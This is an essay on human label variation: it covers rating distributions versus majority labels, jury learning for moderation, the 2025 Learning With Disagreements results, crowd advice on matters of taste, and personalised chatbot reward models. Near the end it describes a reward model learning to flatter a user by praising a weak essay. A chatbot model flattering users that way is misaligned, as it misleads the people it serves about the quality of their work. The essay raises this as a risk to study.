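Delphi answered every question with one verdict, so its users couldn't tell whether people would have agreed about the case or been divided. Some researchers think the spread of judgments is the most useful thing raters provide. They want developers to keep the rating distribution, train models to predict it, and stop assuming that everyone in the minority is mistaken.

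A majority label hides how many raters disagreed with it. Suppose ten people judge two jokes, and six find the first offensive while all ten find the second offensive. Both jokes get the label "offensive", so a model trained on the labels cannot learn that they differ. Yet if the ten are typical, about 40% of people would reject the first label and hardly anyone would reject the second. A developer who labels 1,000 jokes like the first one by majority vote, with ten raters each, discards 4,000 of the 10,000 answers they paid for.

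### From one truth to human label variation

*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) is an early and combative argument against giving each item a single correct label. Raters read medical sentences and chose the relation between two highlighted terms, such as "treats" or "causes". They all chose "treats" for a sentence that called antibiotics the first line of treatment for typhus. They disagreed about another sentence, in which people used DDT during the Second World War to control the insects that carry typhus, with antibiotics in short supply. A careful reader can infer from this that antibiotics treat typhus, but it isn't quite explicit. Aroyo and Welty conclude that the disagreement measures how clear the sentence is.

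They turn this into a score. If $n_j$ raters choose relation $j$, that relation's score for the sentence is

$$\frac{n_j}{\sqrt{\sum_k n_k^2}}.$$

A relation that all ten raters choose scores 1. If they split 6 to 4 between two relations, those relations score 0.83 and 0.55. A sentence's clarity is its highest relation score. Aroyo and Welty give unclear sentences less weight in training and testing, because a machine shouldn't lose many points for failing where people also struggle.

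They also object to detailed guidelines, which in their experience remove disagreement without improving the data. One set of guidelines treated geographic relations as static, so raters had to record Monica Lewinsky as located in the capital based on a sentence about her leaving it. This is a good objection to that guideline, but a weaker one when the developer wants prescriptive labels, as for a platform's hate speech policy.

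Aroyo and Welty also claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative", which their evidence doesn't support. An ambiguous sentence about typhus fails to settle what antibiotics do, but that doesn't make their effect a matter of opinion.

*Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) tested the objection that most disagreement is just noise. It used a task that looks fairly objective, judging how likely one sentence is to be true given that another is true. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed each of 500 sentence pairs to 50 people, who answered on a slider. They then removed 14 people whose answers bore little relation to anyone else's and 37 who had given too few usable answers, which left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

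They reasoned that if disagreement is noise around a true answer, the ratings of a pair should form one bell curve, which may be wide if the pair is hard. If people understand the sentences differently, the ratings should form several peaks. For each pair, they fitted both kinds of curve to most of the ratings and checked which better predicted ten held-back ratings. One peak was enough for most pairs. But in 20% of all pairs, a second peak held more than a fifth of the weight, and the extra peaks generally helped to predict the held-back ratings. For example, people disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful.

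Raters disagreed more when Pavlick and Kwiatkowski gave them more context. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 with single words to 0.41 with whole sentences and 0.56 with paragraphs. Fatigue from reading long passages could explain some of the increase. But fatigue shouldn't create separate peaks in the ratings, and the evidence for such peaks was also stronger with sentences than with single words.

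Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the term that most researchers now use. Human label variation is plausible variation in labels, whether it comes from an ambiguous item, an uncertain rater, a sincere disagreement or a question with several correct answers. It excludes errors such as slips of attention. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the different views can't all hold. Plank accepts a single label for whether a picture contains a bird, but objects to using one for questions such as whether a comment is toxic. The term is useful, but it groups ambiguous questions with differences of taste, even though the two call for different remedies.

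This work grew into a programme called perspectivism. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) distinguishes a weak version, in which developers collect many raters' judgments but may still reduce them to one label, from a strong version, in which they keep all the judgments through training and testing. An ordinary majority vote can satisfy the weak version, so only the strong one breaks with standard practice. Its supporters ask researchers to publish every rater's answers and to say who the raters were. Their motivation is partly political. They are concerned that a model presents a few raters' perceptions to a great many users, and that majority voting removes minority views before anyone can see them. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research from 2020 to 2025, argue that machine learning is still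 caught in a "consensus trap" of treating disagreement as technical noise.

Cabitza and colleagues also want to apply the approach to medicine, where the argument is weaker. They cite a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images and none agreed with the majority on more than 89% of them, so the majority label did not fully represent any of the radiologists. But if a diagnosis can be right or wrong, the majority may be more accurate than the individual radiologists, as with the guesses about Galton's ox.

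### Training on shares and scoring against them

A classifier gives each possible answer $j$ a probability $q_j$. Training usually adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy between a target $p$ and these probabilities:

$$-\sum_j p_j \ln q_j .$$

With a majority label, the target for the first joke is 1 for "offensive" and 0 for "not offensive", so the loss is lowest when the model gives "offensive" a probability of 1. Raising that probability from 0.60 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.51 to 0.01. With the rating distribution, the targets are 0.6 and 0.4, and the same change raises the loss from 0.67 to 1.85, because the loss is lowest when the probability is 0.6.

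A developer can do this without special methods by putting the joke into the training data ten times, labeled offensive in six copies and not offensive in four. Cabitza and colleagues describe this as the easiest method. The average loss over the ten copies equals the cross-entropy against the 60/40 split in the labels.

To score a finished model, researchers can measure how far its probabilities are from the raters' shares. Two common measures are total variation and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

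$$\text{TV} = \tfrac12\sum_j |p_j-q_j|, \qquad \text{KL} = \sum_j p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

Total variation is the share of votes that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. KL is the cross-entropy minus the lowest value it could take for that item, and it grows without limit as a model's probability for an answer that people actually gave approaches zero. Here is how three models would do on the joke that split raters 6 to 4:

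| Model's probability of "offensive" | Agrees with majority label | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | yes | 0.39 | 1.18 |
| 0.55 | yes | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.45 | no | 0.15 | 0.045 |

The first two models tie on accuracy against the majority label, and the third comes last. The overconfident model comes last by a wide margin on both distances.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether a classifier's probabilities reflect human disagreement without being trained to. They used BERT, a language model they had trained on single labels. Its probabilities poorly matched the shares of people giving each answer, even on pairs where it got the most popular answer right. It sometimes gave one answer nearly all the probability when people were divided, or split the probability between answers when people agreed. The probabilities mostly reflected how confident the model was on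 a whole dataset.

Training on shares may also improve ordinary accuracy. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) compares two models that detect enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated part. The model trained on rating distributions found 70.6% of the implicit cases, while the one trained on majority labels found 60.8%. Raters disagree most about these cases, and a majority vote tends to label them as having no enthymeme. The models also had different training objectives, so the gain may not all come from the information in the disagreement.

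On this view, more raters clearly help, because each one makes the estimated share of raters who choose each answer more precise. Under majority voting, an eleventh rater matters only if the vote is close. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) argues that small panels and majority voting hide the diversity of opinion in most datasets. In Aroyo and Welty's experiments, the shares stabilized at 15 to 20 raters per sentence.

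### Choosing a jury

A forecast that 40% of people will call a comment toxic leaves out which 40%. If they are the people the comment is about, a moderator may want to give their views more weight. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system that lets the moderator do so openly:

1. The developer trains a model on each rater's separate answers. Its inputs are the comment, the rater's identity and the demographic groups that the rater belongs to.
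2. The moderator fills twelve jury seats by describing who should sit in them, for instance six women and six men, with a third of the seats for Black jurors.
3. For a new comment, the software picks raters who fit the seats, predicts the toxicity score each would give, and averages the twelve.
4. It repeats this with 100 different juries that fit the same description and reports the median of their averages, along with how often the verdict changed.

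The software can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

Gordon and colleagues used 107,620 social media comments, each rated from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. On new comments, their jury learning model's predictions of an individual's rating were off by 0.61 points on average. A standard classifier, which makes one prediction for everybody, was off by 0.90. The classifier's error was largest for Black raters, at 1.12, compared with 0.65 for jury learning. Jury learning also predicted the average of ten particular raters more accurately, with an error of 0.27 against the classifier's 0.41.

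A version given only each rater's demographic groups had an error of 0.81. So groups account for less than a third of the improvement, and most of it comes from data on how the particular person rated other comments. Filling seats by demographic description alone is therefore risky, since two jurors who fit the same description may vote quite differently. Gordon and colleagues model individuals partly for this reason, and their interface shows where each juror falls within the group.

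They then asked moderators from Reddit and Discord to design juries. In the 16 juries they could analyse, the share of non-White jurors was 2.9 times that among the dataset's raters, and the juries' verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on about 14% of comments. The comparison changed both the model and the jurors, so some of those differences may be due to the new model. The comments whose verdicts changed were more divisive than the rest, as expected, because almost any jury gives the same verdict on a comment that nearly everyone finds toxic.

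None of this shows that the new verdicts were better. Gordon and colleagues say they are offering a fairer procedure but can't guarantee fair outcomes. A moderator who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier. Organisations could also use a simulated jury to avoid blame for their own decisions, so Gordon and colleagues want them to publish the jury's composition and remain accountable for the verdicts.

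### The 2025 Learning With Disagreements task

Researchers have compared these methods in a series of open competitions called Learning With Disagreements. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) describes the second, which used only subjective tasks such as detecting offensive language. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. Teams could predict the distribution of ratings for each item, each rater's individual answer, or both.

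The organisers dropped cross-entropy as a score because it can rate a poor forecast above a perfect one. A perfect forecast for the joke that split raters 6 to 4 has a cross-entropy of 0.67, while a poor forecast of 0.55 for the joke that everybody found offensive gets 0.60, and lower is better. For irony and inference, the organisers used the Manhattan distance, which is twice the total variation. For the two tasks with numerical scales, they used the Wasserstein distance, the average number of scale steps the predicted votes would have to move to match the actual votes. When the rater said 6, this penalises a forecast of 5 less than a forecast of 1.

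In the table, lower is better, and the baseline always predicts whatever was most common in the training data.

| What people judged | Items | People in the pool | Error on distributions: best team / baseline | Error on individuals: best team / baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a reply is ironic (nine languages) | 18,778 | 506 | 0.422 / 0.518 | 0.289 / 0.316 |
| How sarcastic a reply is, 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 | 0.746 / 1.170 | 0.156 / 0.239 |
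| Whether two questions mean the same, −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 | 0.983 / 3.231 | 0.080 / 0.362 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 500 | 4 | 0.233 / 0.595 | 0.124 / 0.345 |

Opt-ICL, by Taylor Sorensen and Yejin Choi, came first overall in both tasks and won on irony and sarcasm, although two teams tied with it on distributions. Its developers first trained the large language model on more than 40 other datasets with plenty of disagreement. To predict a person's answer, it uses as many of that person's earlier ratings as will fit in the prompt. A smaller BERT-based system, twinhter, did best on the two datasets where the same four people had rated everything.

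The three leading systems all predicted individuals' ratings first and then added up the predictions to get a distribution. For Opt-ICL, examples of a person's past ratings made a large difference and demographic information made almost none, which fits the pattern in jury learning. But demographics, especially nationality and ethnicity, helped one of the smaller systems. On irony, a team called PromotionGo used no information about the raters and still tied for first place at predicting distributions.

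Irony was by far the hardest to improve on. Always giving the most common answer would be wrong about individuals 31.6% of the time, and the best system was wrong 28.9% of the time. For distributions, the best system missed the shares by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. The 21-point error may be closer to the limit than it sounds, because the typical item had about five ratings. If a population is evenly divided, even a perfect forecast would miss the shares in a random sample of five people by 19 points on average.

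The systems did well on the last two datasets, but they had only four people to learn, and the leading systems also used the written explanations those people gave for their answers. In all four datasets, everyone in the test data also appeared in the training data. The competition therefore showed that models can learn the habits of raters in their training data, but it didn't test whether they can predict the answers of new raters.

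Research since then has mostly extended the approach. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) applies rating distributions to texts that may express several emotions at different intensities. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) tests models that handle both images and text, and reports results separately for items raters agreed on and items they didn't. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) goes beyond labels and trains models to reproduce how each rater explains their choices.

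### Careless raters also produce a spread

The main objection to all this is that a distribution mixes sincere differences with carelessness and confusion. Suppose that everyone who reads a joke properly finds it offensive, but a fifth of the raters click at random. Half of the random clicks land on "not offensive", so the shares come out at 90% and 10%, and the joke seems to have a dissenting minority that doesn't exist. In general, if a fraction $c$ of raters click at random between two answers and a share $s$ of the careful ones say yes, the observed share is

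$$(1-c)\,s + \frac{c}{2}.$$

Hiring 10,000 raters would only estimate the 90% more precisely. A majority vote among many raters would be unaffected, because the observed share is above one half whenever $s$ is. Developers who keep the distribution therefore lose majority voting's protection against random clicking and have to find the careless raters some other way.

Aroyo and Welty identify poor workers by comparing raters with one another. They set aside the least clear sentences, then flag anyone who regularly disagrees with the crowd and doesn't tend to agree with any other individual. They report that such measures are more than 90% effective at identifying poor workers. The second condition protects raters who share a minority view, such as the three who always preferred the detailed chatbot reply. It doesn't protect a person whose sincere view is rare, because their ratings look like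 those of someone clicking at random.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's two peaks are better evidence, since random clicking wouldn't produce them. But a second peak would also appear if some raters were careless in the same way, for instance by leaving a slider where it started, or if raters understood the instructions in two different ways. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski deliberately kept their instructions short, and fuller instructions can remove a great deal of disagreement, as they did in Röttger and colleagues' experiment.

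The most direct reply is to ask raters for their reasons. VariErr, the source of the inference dataset in the 2025 competition, had four people label each item and explain their labels. In a second round, all four judged whether each label and explanation made sense, including their own. If a rater rejects their own label in the second round, it was probably a slip. If they stand by it and the others reject it, the difference is more likely to be sincere. The second round took 7,732 judgments for 500 items, so few developers will do it on a large scale.

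Perspectivists acknowledge the problem of separating errors from signal. Plank calls it an important challenge, and Cabitza and colleagues ask under what conditions it is possible at all. Some recent work considers both sources of variation together. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes a statistical model with one part for each rater's belief about the right label and another for how reliably they express it. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) uses manual analysis to examine how much of the variation in one language task comes from raters misreading the text. An unfiltered distribution of judgments is probably best read as an upper limit on how much people really differ, at least when the errors are random.

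### Acting on a distribution

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest passing the uncertainty along so that whoever uses a model's output can decide how to handle it. But someone eventually has to make a decision. For example, a platform has to either remove a joke or keep it, even if raters are split 60 to 40.

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) proposes scoring those choices, when there is no right answer, by comparing a classifier with one rater at a time and averaging the scores, instead of comparing it with the majority vote. Calling the divisive joke offensive earns 0.6 points, and calling it inoffensive earns 0.4. For the joke that everyone found offensive, the scores are 1 and 0. A mistake on the second joke therefore loses five times as many points as one on the first, while scoring against majority labels would treat them as equally bad. The best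 possible average over the two jokes is 0.8, so a classifier that scores 80% may have nothing left to improve.

The winning answer for each joke is still the majority's, however. Keeping the distribution changes the decision only if the two kinds of mistake have different costs or some people's views count for more. Jury learning adjusts whose views count. For the costs, let $a$ be the harm to each offended person if the joke stays up, and $b$ the harm to each other person if it comes down. Removing the joke does less total harm when the share of offended people is greater than

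$$\frac{b}{a+b}.$$

If the harms are equal, this is the majority rule. If being offended is twice as bad as missing a joke, the threshold drops to one third, and a joke that offends 40% of people should be removed. Asking raters whether they find the joke offensive doesn't reveal the values of $a$ and $b$. But a platform that has chosen those values still needs to know what share of people each joke offends, because majority labels mark a joke that offends 40% of people "not offensive", the same as one that offends nobody.

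## The view that each person's own taste is the standard

On this view, a judgment of taste is right or wrong only for the person who will live with the result. Someone choosing a film for the evening only has to please themselves, whereas a platform has to keep or remove a joke for all its users. If a film bores Ann, it was a bad choice for her, even if 90% of viewers loved it.

The ground truth for Ann is how much she likes the film once she has seen it, and other people's ratings are forecasts of that. The identity that explained the result with Galton's ox also applies to these forecasts, with Ann's enjoyment in place of the ox's weight. A crowd's ratings are useful to Ann only to the extent that they predict her enjoyment.

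### What one person gains from a crowd

In the model by Müller-Trede and colleagues, the gain from asking a crowd depends on the crowd's similarity to the person, how much its members differ from one another, and taste discrimination. Taste discrimination is how clearly people can tell what they like from what they don't, which the model treats as a ratio of signal to noise. For example, a metal fan may have a firm opinion about every track on an album whose tracks all sound the same to somebody else.

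Fujisaki, Honda and Ueda (2022), in *A simple cognitive method to improve the prediction of matters of taste*, set out how the model divides up the error when an adviser's ratings $a$ serve as forecasts of a person's ratings $p$:

$$\text{mean squared error} = (M_a-M_p)^2 + (\sigma_a-\rho\,\sigma_p)^2 + (1-\rho^2)\,\sigma_p^2 .$$

Here $M$ is a mean, $\sigma$ is a standard deviation, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sets of ratings. The first term is large if the adviser scores everything higher or lower than the person does. The second is large if the adviser's ratings vary too much for how well they predict the person's. For example, if the two sets of ratings have the same spread and correlate at 0.2, and the adviser rates a song 20 points above the adviser's average, the person should be expected to rate it only 4 points above their own average. The last term is the error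 that remains after the best possible rescaling of the adviser's ratings.

Suppose everyone rates songs from 0 to 100 with the same mean and a standard deviation of 25, and any two people's ratings correlate at 0.2. The first term is then zero.

| Advisers averaged | Error from too much variation | Error that rescaling can't remove | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
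| 10 | 14 | 536 | 550 |
| no limit | 0 | 500 | 500 |

Predicting that Ann will give every song her average rating would have an error of 625, so one stranger's unadjusted ratings, with an error of 1,000, are worse than no advice. Ten strangers are only slightly better than no advice. They improve on one stranger mostly because their average is less extreme. Ann could get much of that improvement from a single stranger by shrinking that stranger's ratings to a fifth of their distance from the mean, which would cut the error to 600.

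The same algebra shows what similarity and diversity do. If $K$ advisers each correlate at $r$ with Ann and at $s$ with one another, the error of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left[\,1+s+\frac{1-s}{K}-2r\,\right].$$

Ten advisers who each correlate with Ann at 0.4 have an error of about 413 if they also correlate with one another at 0.4, and 300 if they correlate with one another at only 0.2. So the best advisers resemble Ann but not each other, and such a group is hard to find. If ten people agreed perfectly with Ann, they would also agree perfectly with one another, so asking more than one of them would add nothing.

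IESE Insight's *Taste Test* describes two laboratory studies in which Müller-Trede and colleagues tested the model. In the music study, 108 participants rated how much they liked pieces from many genres and how familiar they were with them. In the film study, people watched clips from short films, predicted how much they would enjoy the whole films, and rated the films after seeing them a week later. In both studies, simple averages of other participants' judgments helped predict what a given participant would like. According to IESE Insight, 10 to 15 opinions is a good size for a small crowd with the right mix of similarity and diversity. Even a randomly chosen crowd doesn't need to be much bigger. When $s = r$, the error is $\sigma^2(1-r)(1+1/K)$, so going from one adviser to ten gives 90% of the improvement that an unlimited crowd would.

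Whom a person should ask for advice depends on how finely they discriminate. Someone who barely knows a kind of music can learn from almost anybody, while someone who knows it well does better with people of similar taste. People seem to have some sense of this. Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2011), in *Receiving advice on matters of taste*, found that highly discriminating people preferred a similar adviser's opinion to the majority's, and that this preference was weaker among less discriminating people.

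Fujisaki and colleagues repeated the music set-up with 56 Japanese students and 24 one-minute excerpts. They also asked the students how much the average person would like each excerpt. Predicting one student's liking from another's gave a squared error of roughly 870 (the sum of the midpoints of the intervals they report for the three terms). Averaging the predicting student's own liking with their guess about the average person reduced the error to about 670. Most of the drop came from the second term, as it does when a crowd grows. The blended forecast was about as accurate as the average liking of 1.92 students. For paintings, which 543 adults rated, it was only as accurate as the average liking of 1.36 people.

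### Letting people pass

Fujisaki and Yang (2026), in *Silence Routing*, reused those 56 students' ratings to test whether some students would have helped more by saying nothing. Their procedure works like this:

1. Each student contributes only on the songs they found easiest to judge, and stays silent on the rest. The researchers choose how large a share of songs that is.
2. Among the students still contributing to a song, those whose own liking differs most from their guess about the public report the guess instead, up to a fixed number of students.
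3. The researchers average whatever is left and compare its error with that of an average of everyone's own liking.

The reason for the switch is that a student who gives a song 80 but expects the public to give it 20 probably knows that their taste is unusual, so their guess about the public may predict somebody else's rating better than their own rating does.

The error fell across many settings, as long as the procedure silenced enough difficult judgments and enough students switched to guesses. When nobody was allowed to stay silent, no setting gave a stable improvement. These results cover only songs that at least one student was still eligible to judge, so a strict setting can leave a listener with no forecast for some songs. The results also come from a single set of 56 students and 24 songs, which is a small basis for a general rule.

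It is a little odd that silence helps, because the earlier analysis of the same data found that a student's rating predicted other students' ratings better when the song had been hard to judge. The fitted squared error was about 1,030 for songs that were not at all hard to judge and 710 for songs at the middle of the difficulty scale. I suspect that undecided people give middling ratings, which are safe forecasts when they come from one person. An average of many people's ratings is close to the middle anyway, and firm opinions probably add more information to it.

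The routing does not depend on who will listen, so a listener with unusual taste gets the same forecast as everyone else, though the routing can improve a general forecast.

### Finding people with similar taste

Someone with unusual taste might do better to ask people with similar taste. Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2017), in *Social learning strategies for matters of taste*, give the example of Sofia, choosing between *Batman* and *Fantastic Four*. Her five friends rate *Batman* higher on average, 3.2 to 2.6. But Bob, who gave three earlier films exactly the same scores as Sofia did, prefers *Fantastic Four*. Sofia has to decide whether three films are enough to show that Bob shares her taste.

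To find out how much shared experience it takes, they simulated this choice with the Jester dataset, in which people rated jokes from −10 to +10. They used 14,000 people who had rated all 100 jokes and divided them at random into communities of 250. They held back 25 jokes and gave each strategy the ratings of between 5 and 75 of the other jokes. Each strategy then picked which of two held-back jokes a person had found funnier, for all 300 possible pairs. They repeated the procedure 2,000 times.

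| Strategy | Whose ratings it uses |
|---|---|
| Whole crowd | everyone's, with equal weight |
| Similar crowd | those of everyone whose past ratings correlate with the person's above a threshold |
| Similarity-weighted crowd | everyone's, with more weight for more similar people |
| Clique | those of the ten most similar people |
| Doppelgänger | those of the single most similar person |

Copying a random person picked the right joke about 54% of the time, so these people shared only a little of their sense of humour. With very few rated jokes, the whole crowd and the similar crowd did best. The clique and the similarity-weighted crowd overtook the whole crowd after about 15 jokes, but the clique overtook the similar crowd only after about 35. Strategies that relied mostly on averaging were best for more than 80% of people at the lowest level of experience and for only 10% at the highest.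 The doppelgänger was the best choice for almost no one.

Similarity is hard to estimate from a few jokes. When the true correlation between two people is small, an estimate based on $n$ jokes has a standard error of roughly $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.5 for five jokes, 0.27 for 15 and 0.12 for 75. The measured correlations between people averaged 0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.13, so after five jokes the people who look most similar to Sofia have mostly agreed with her by luck. The whole crowd's average is biased for anyone with unusual taste, but it has no variance, because it doesn't depend on which jokes that person happened to rate. Choosing similar people reduces the bias but adds variance, which shrinks with more ratings.

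The 15-joke crossover is an average over very different people. The whole crowd picked correctly more than 70% of the time for people with mainstream taste, but did worse than a coin toss for people whose taste ran against the majority's. Some mainstream people never gained from looking for similar others, even after 75 jokes. Analytis and colleagues point out that friends tend to be alike already, so real people might need more shared experience before being selective helps.

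On this view, critics have no authority except as predictors of a person's own taste. Analytis and colleagues used the Bordeaux data, in which wine critics agreed with amateurs fairly well, to predict which of two wines an amateur would rate higher. For the average amateur, predictions based only on critics' ratings were right over 3 percentage points more often than those based only on other amateurs' ratings. Even the single most similar critic was a better predictor than several similar amateurs combined. The critics were more consistent. They had also each rated 53% of the wines on average, compared with 5% for the amateurs, which gave far more overlap for estimating similarity. An earlier study of films that they cite slightly favoured amateurs, perhaps because more people can afford to watch many films than to drink many Bordeaux wines.

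### A reward model with weights for each user

AI developers face Sofia's problem when they train a chatbot. A reward model is a model that scores replies, and developers use its scores to train another model or to choose among its replies. Most reward models learn from everyone's comparisons pooled together, as *PerSPL* (2026) notes. They usually assume that the probability of someone preferring reply A to reply B is

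$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}},$$

where $r$ is a single scoring function for all users. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes what happens if one user prefers a formal reply and another prefers a casual one. The model gives the two replies about the same score, which suits neither user.

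*LoRe* (2025) replaces the single function with a few shared ones and a short list of weights for each user:

1. A language model reads a reply, and a trained layer turns its internal representation into a handful of scores, $R_1, \dots, R_m$.
2. User $u$'s reward for the reply is $r_u = w_{u1}R_1 + \dots + w_{um}R_m$. Training fits the scoring functions to everybody's comparisons, and the weights to each user's own.
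3. When a new user arrives, the scoring functions stay fixed. The developer fits only that user's weights, using a few comparisons.
4. The chatbot's candidate replies then get scores under the new user's weights.

Suppose there are two scores, one that happens to track detail and another that tracks warmth. Reply A scores 2 for detail and 0 for warmth, and reply B scores 0 for detail and 1 for warmth. Ann's weights are 1 for detail and 0.5 for warmth, so A gets 2 points and B gets 0.5, and the formula gives an 82% chance that she prefers A. Bob's weights are 0.2 and 1.5, so the chance that he prefers A is 25%. A model with the average of their weights, 0.6 and 1.0, gives 55%, close to the useless tie that pooling produces.

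A third user, Cy, starts with those average weights and picks A. A standard training update adds to the weights the surprise, $1-0.55$, multiplied by the difference between the replies' scores and by a step size. With a step size of 1, Cy's weights become 1.5 and 0.55, and the predicted chance that Cy prefers A jumps from 55% to 92%, which is a lot to conclude from one answer. With a smaller step, one answer would change the prediction less, but the model would learn Cy's taste more slowly. Sofia faced the same trade-off with Bob.

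*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses a similar weighted sum and tries to learn each user's weights from fewer answers. It uses active learning, which means choosing the questions whose answers should be most informative about those weights.

Another approach is to look for a few types of taste and match each user to one. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, do this without knowing which group any rater belongs to. Their algorithm starts with many candidate reward functions and puts the raters' comparisons in random order. It keeps the candidates that rank the first pair as the rater did, then narrows those using the second pair, and so on until one is left. It skips any pair on which no remaining candidate agrees with the rater's choice. Different orders favour different candidates, so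 repeating the process, with small random changes to the survivors, yields a set of functions that suit different groups. A developer can then choose one for a new user based on a few of that user's answers. This could produce a reward function that fits the three raters who always preferred the detailed chatbot reply and would lose every time under majority voting.

### Predicting which pictures someone will like

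Researchers who predict how much a person will like an image also usually start with many people's ratings, even if they reject the average as a standard. *XPASS-Vis* (2026) tests predictors trained first on many people's ratings and then on 100 ratings from one person. *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* (2026) notes that personalised methods typically need a large general dataset first.

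Jadhav, Beriwala and Kim (2026), in *Undertone*, make the role of the crowd explicit. They take features of each image from AI models that they leave unchanged, and predict a person's rating as a weighted sum of those features. Other raters' weights supply a starting estimate, centred on the crowd's average weights, and the new person's ratings pull it towards weights of their own. For a single weight, the standard form of this calculation is

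$$\hat{w} = \mu + \frac{n}{n+\lambda}\,(w_{\text{own}}-\mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the crowd's weight, $w_{\text{own}}$ is the weight estimated from the person's $n$ ratings alone, and $\lambda$ is the noise in one rating relative to how much people really differ on this weight. If $\lambda$ is 30, ten ratings move the estimate a quarter of the way from the crowd's weight to the person's own, and 100 ratings move it 77% of the way. If people hardly differ in how they weigh a feature, $\lambda$ is large and the estimate stays near the crowd's.

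Personal ratings helped most where people's taste was unusual. With 100 ratings per person, Jadhav and colleagues report an average gain of 0.037 on their accuracy measure. The gain was 0.067 for the raters who agreed least with the crowd, and 0.206 for a set of artworks. People also tend to agree least about artworks, so the crowd's average leaves more variation for personal ratings to explain.

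### How many ratings are enough

An obvious objection is that nobody has enough data about one person. A pooled model can learn from a million comparisons, while a new user may have made five. Jadhav and colleagues found that fitting a separate model to each person from scratch fails with ten ratings. A good reply is to start with the pooled model, so that someone who has rated nothing gets the crowd's forecast.

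Some results suggest that a model can learn a user's taste from a few answers. *P-GenRM* (2026) tests a personalised reward model on users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' replies. Its accuracy was 59.8% with one earlier comparison per user, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. These figures don't show how many comparisons the model needed to beat a pooled model. Adding 50 taste types raised accuracy from 72.7% to 74.3%, a gain within the margin of error. On PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, it raised accuracy from 65.3% to 67.5%, a gain larger than the margin of error. Using 100 or 125 types was no better than using 50.

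Other studies use many more judgments from each person. For Reddit summaries, *One Adapts to Any* (2026) adapts its model to each new user with 50 comparisons. There is probably no general threshold, because the number needed depends on how unusual the person is and how good a starting point the crowd provides. The clearest crossover is still at about 15 jokes in the Jester simulations, which used a simple method without an AI model.

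Many of the reported successes also involve simulated users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests on three widely used benchmarks. Two construct users who care about different qualities in a reply, and the third simulates users by combining existing reward models in different proportions. A method that represents each user as a weighted sum of reward functions should do well on the third benchmark because its users were built that way, but real people get tired and change their minds.

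Developers have also tried to use fewer labels. PerSPL trains a model on a small number of each user's comparisons, uses it to predict how that user would judge a shared pool of unlabelled replies, and then trains on those predictions too. This may make a few comparisons more useful, but if they misrepresent the user's taste, the predicted labels could repeat the error. *Personalized Image Aesthetic Assessment via Preference-rich Sample Mining and Cohort Merging* (2026) draws on groups of other raters and looks for the person's most informative ratings.

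Comparisons may not even be necessary. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) uses only what a person has already written, such as old product reviews, and roughly matches one of the strongest personalised reward models that learn from labelled comparisons. However, the test measures word overlap with a reference text, so a reply could score well without being one the person would enjoy.

### Flattery, narrowing and shared rules

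More data won't help if people give high ratings to the wrong thing. Suppose Ann writes a weak essay and prefers the chatbot reply that praises it. A model that fits Ann's taste well will learn to praise weak essays. Pooling offers some protection, because strangers have no reason to want Ann's essay to be good. But pooling would fail if most people preferred flattering replies in general.

Defenders of individual taste can answer that the standard is what Ann thinks after living with the result. Once an editor has rejected the essay, Ann may wish that the chatbot had been harsher. The film study by Müller-Trede and colleagues shows how to collect that kind of judgment, by asking people again after they have seen the whole film. This is slower than recording which reply someone clicks on, but it measures the judgment that counts on this view. This answer doesn't cover someone who never stops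 enjoying flattery. If the flattery is still bad for them, the reason must be something other than their taste.

Personalisation can also narrow what people see. If three early comparisons wrongly suggest that Ann dislikes jazz, a system that recommends only what it expects her to like may never play any, and so never get the rating that would correct the mistake. A system fitted to Hume's reader at twenty could still be recommending Ovid when that reader is fifty. The usual remedy is to include some items the person may or may not like, which is close to what active learning does. Pooling doesn't prevent narrowing, because a single shared ranking can leave out jazz for everyone.

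The view has most trouble with decisions that must be the same for everyone. A user may sincerely prefer a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent, but other people would have to live with the result, so by the view's own criterion that user's preference can't be the standard. A developer can set rules on such matters for everyone and let users personalise only within them, for example by choosing a formal or casual tone. Jokes are harder to classify, because the same joke might be private in a chat with one person and public in a feed that thousands read.

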